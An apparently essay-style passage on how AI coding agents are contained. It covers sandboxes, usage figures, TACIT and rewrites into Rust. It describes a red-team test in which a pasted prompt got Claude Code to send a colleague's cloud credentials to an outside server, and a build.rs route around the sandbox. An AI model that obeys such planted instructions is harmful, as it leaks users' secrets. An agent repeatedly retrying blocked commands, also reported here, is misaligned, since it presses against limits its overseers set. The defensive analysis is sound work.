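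GitHub has moved more slowly. In February, GitHub (2026) introduced an experimental sandbox for terminal commands in the editor VS Code, for macOS and Linux only. In June it released a preview of a local sandbox for Copilot on macOS, Linux and Windows. According to GitHub (2026), users turn this sandbox on for each session, though a company can enforce it on its employees' computers.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which always runs code inside a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. Most Claude Code users are developers, who can often judge these commands themselves.

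But expertise doesn't help a user who isn't suspicious. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but it included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A sandbox that blocked unfamiliar destinations would have stopped the transfer even if no one noticed the instruction.

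Default sandboxes still have gaps. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Zed don't cover the agent's file-editing tools. Zed gives the example of an agent adding a `build.rs` file to a Rust project. Rust runs this file automatically when someone builds the project, so a user who builds it in an ordinary terminal runs the agent's code with no sandbox.

### What the usage figures measure

The most direct figure for agents comes from Cursor's undated article *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland), which reports that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. Cursor had rolled the sandbox out gradually, so the figure doesn't show whether the other requests came from users who had turned it off or had never received it.

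Cursor introduced its sandbox partly to interrupt users less. Commands inside it can run without approval, and sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The two percentages count different events, so they don't show which sandbox works better. Fewer interruptions give developers a reason to use a sandbox even if they never think about attacks.

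Developers also seem to want fewer approval prompts as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often. The sandbox suits experienced users because it doesn't need anyone to watch each step.

Public code provides another measure of adoption, since developers often store an agent's settings alongside their projects. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) found lists of forbidden commands for Claude Code in 24,453 GitHub repositories, compared with 1,253 for the coding agent OpenCode and 142 for Codex.

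These counts show that thousands of developers have written security rules for an agent, or accepted rules that the agent wrote for them. The share of developers who did so is unknown, because nobody knows how many repositories were candidates. The counts also don't provide a way to rank the agents. Codex relied on its sandbox and the model's judgement until it gained command rules, so its users had less time to write any. GitHub Copilot CLI keeps its list of rules outside the project folder, where a search of public repositories can't find it.

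The rules that are easiest to count are among the weakest because they only match a command's text. A large number of lists of these rules is therefore better evidence that developers worry about their agents than that they have contained them.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), a broader study, found configuration files for AI agents in only 846 of 10,008 public repositories (8.45%). The sample wasn't random, because it included only repositories with at least one of the kinds of configuration file the study tracked. Many agent files contain only written advice to the model, such as which coding style to follow, so the share of sampled projects with enforceable rules is probably lower than 8.45%. However, some developers keep their rules in private settings that the study couldn't count.

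### The cost of switching

A team that adopts TACIT needs a shared library to control access to files, commands and secrets. Odersky and colleagues put its size at about 1,000 lines of Scala. The team also needs code that describes the tools for its particular kind of work. In the researchers' tests, this code took a few hundred lines each for an airline and an online shop, about as many as the ordinary tool descriptions it replaced.

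A team can adopt TACIT without rewriting its agent. TACIT runs as a separate server that existing agents, including Claude Code and Copilot, can connect to, and only the programs the model submits have to be in Scala. This makes TACIT much easier to try than a new language that the whole application must be written in.

Finding people with the right expertise is harder than writing a thousand lines of code, because whoever writes or changes the shared library has to understand capture checking. Odersky and colleagues know of no other production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, so few programmers can have learned it elsewhere. Writing tool descriptions takes less knowledge because they consist mostly of data types and function signatures.

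Developers may be reluctant to adopt security tools that stop agents from completing tasks. ELBA's policies, for example, prevented agents from completing many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Sandboxes face less resistance because they remove interruptions that developers already dislike.

Even adding a sandbox to an agent takes work. When Betts and colleagues first tested their sandbox, the agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. They had to change Cursor's harness so that the model could see which restriction had caused each error.

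AI reduces some of the work of adopting safer languages and tools. Models already write the Scala that TACIT needs, even though their training data contains few examples of capture checking. Odersky and colleagues add that an agent can draft the tool descriptions from existing ones, for people to review before the agent starts work.

Checking the shared library is different because it belongs to TACIT's trusted base, where one mistake could expose every secret that the library protects. A model might write the thousand lines in minutes, but someone who understands capture checking still has to decide whether they are right. Such experts are scarce, though one expert's review can serve every team that shares the library.

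Faster programming will not recover every lost task, because some policies forbid the task itself, such as paying a new supplier whose account number appears only in an untrusted file.

### Rewriting old programs in Rust

Agents may have a larger effect on which languages developers choose for ordinary software. In *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013) studied more than 200,000 open-source projects and surveyed thousands of programmers. Existing code, available libraries and the programmers' experience strongly influenced which language they chose. Reliability and speed mattered much less.

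The difficulty of switching was a serious obstacle to adopting a language such as Rust. A team with half a million lines of C++ and years of experience in it would have had to pay for a rewrite, retrain its staff and risk new bugs before it saw any benefit from memory safety.

Two projects from 2026 show how much less labor a rewrite now takes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or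 two.

A move to Rust doesn't by itself show that a team was worried about attacks, because Rust is also fast and its compiler catches many ordinary mistakes. But safe Rust prevents the same memory errors, and so gives the same security benefit, whatever the team's reason for choosing it.

The benefit depends on how the new code uses Rust. A translation that copied the old program's raw pointers into `unsafe` blocks would keep much of the old risk. The share of unsafe code is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the number of lines an agent translated.

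Rust is also growing quickly where teams write new code. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) quotes the Rust developer David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much of the company's own Rust code so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined.

Some of this growth probably reflects agents writing more code of every kind. In Tolnay's figures, TypeScript, a language used mainly for web applications, grew even faster, by 1,200% in a year. So Meta's figure shows a large increase in Rust code, but it doesn't show how many Rust projects would otherwise have used C++.

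### Which languages suit agents

Matsakis, who helped design Rust and admits an obvious bias, gives three reasons for its popularity. First, agents make it easy to try an unfamiliar language. Second, if every language is equally easy to write, a developer may as well pick one whose programs run fast. Third, Rust's compiler rejects many of an agent's mistakes before anyone runs the program. Matsakis presents this mainly as a gain in reliability and says little about defence against attackers.

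The compiler matters more when agents write the code because their mistakes are harder to predict. Matsakis describes programs that pass the first few tests and then fail the next in a way no human programmer would expect, because the agent has misunderstood the whole task. Types catch some of these mistakes, but Matsakis warns that they can't show whether the program does what its user wanted.

José Valim, who created the language Elixir, expects agents to change what language designers compete on. For years, designers have added shortcuts that save people typing. Valim (2026) argues in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era* that these shortcuts matter less now because repetitive code isn't a problem for agents. When Valim used agents to write Elixir, Rust and Lean, the differences in syntax seemed to cause agents much less trouble than they cause people. On this view, a new language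 whose syntax is meant to help agents mostly works around the limits of current models.

Designers could use that freedom to offer stronger guarantees. Many languages let programmers leave out a function's types because the compiler can infer them from the code. But a compiler can generally check more kinds of type than it can infer, so a language that has to infer every type gives up some guarantees. Agents could write the types out in full. For example, a language could require every payment function to declare that it accepts only accounts from the user's own records, even if people would find those declarations tedious.

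Valim doesn't expect one method to provide every guarantee. Types and proofs can establish some properties before a program runs, while isolation and automatic memory management can enforce others as it runs. Elixir, for instance, divides a program into isolated processes that communicate by sending messages. Some algorithms fit this design badly, but programs that fit it get protection from certain failures without a proof.

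Agents could also weaken the advantage that popular languages get from their libraries. If a model can quickly port a library or build one from a published algorithm, a small language can catch up. That would remove one of the strongest influences on language adoption that Meyerovich and Rabkin found, and developers would be freer to choose a language for its guarantees.

But Valim warns that the same change gives developers less reason to work together on a shared library, because each can ask an agent for exactly the library they need. This could hurt security in particular. Google's database library protects hundreds of applications because they all use the same code, which experts review. If an agent wrote a separate library for each application, the experts would have hundreds of libraries to review instead of one.
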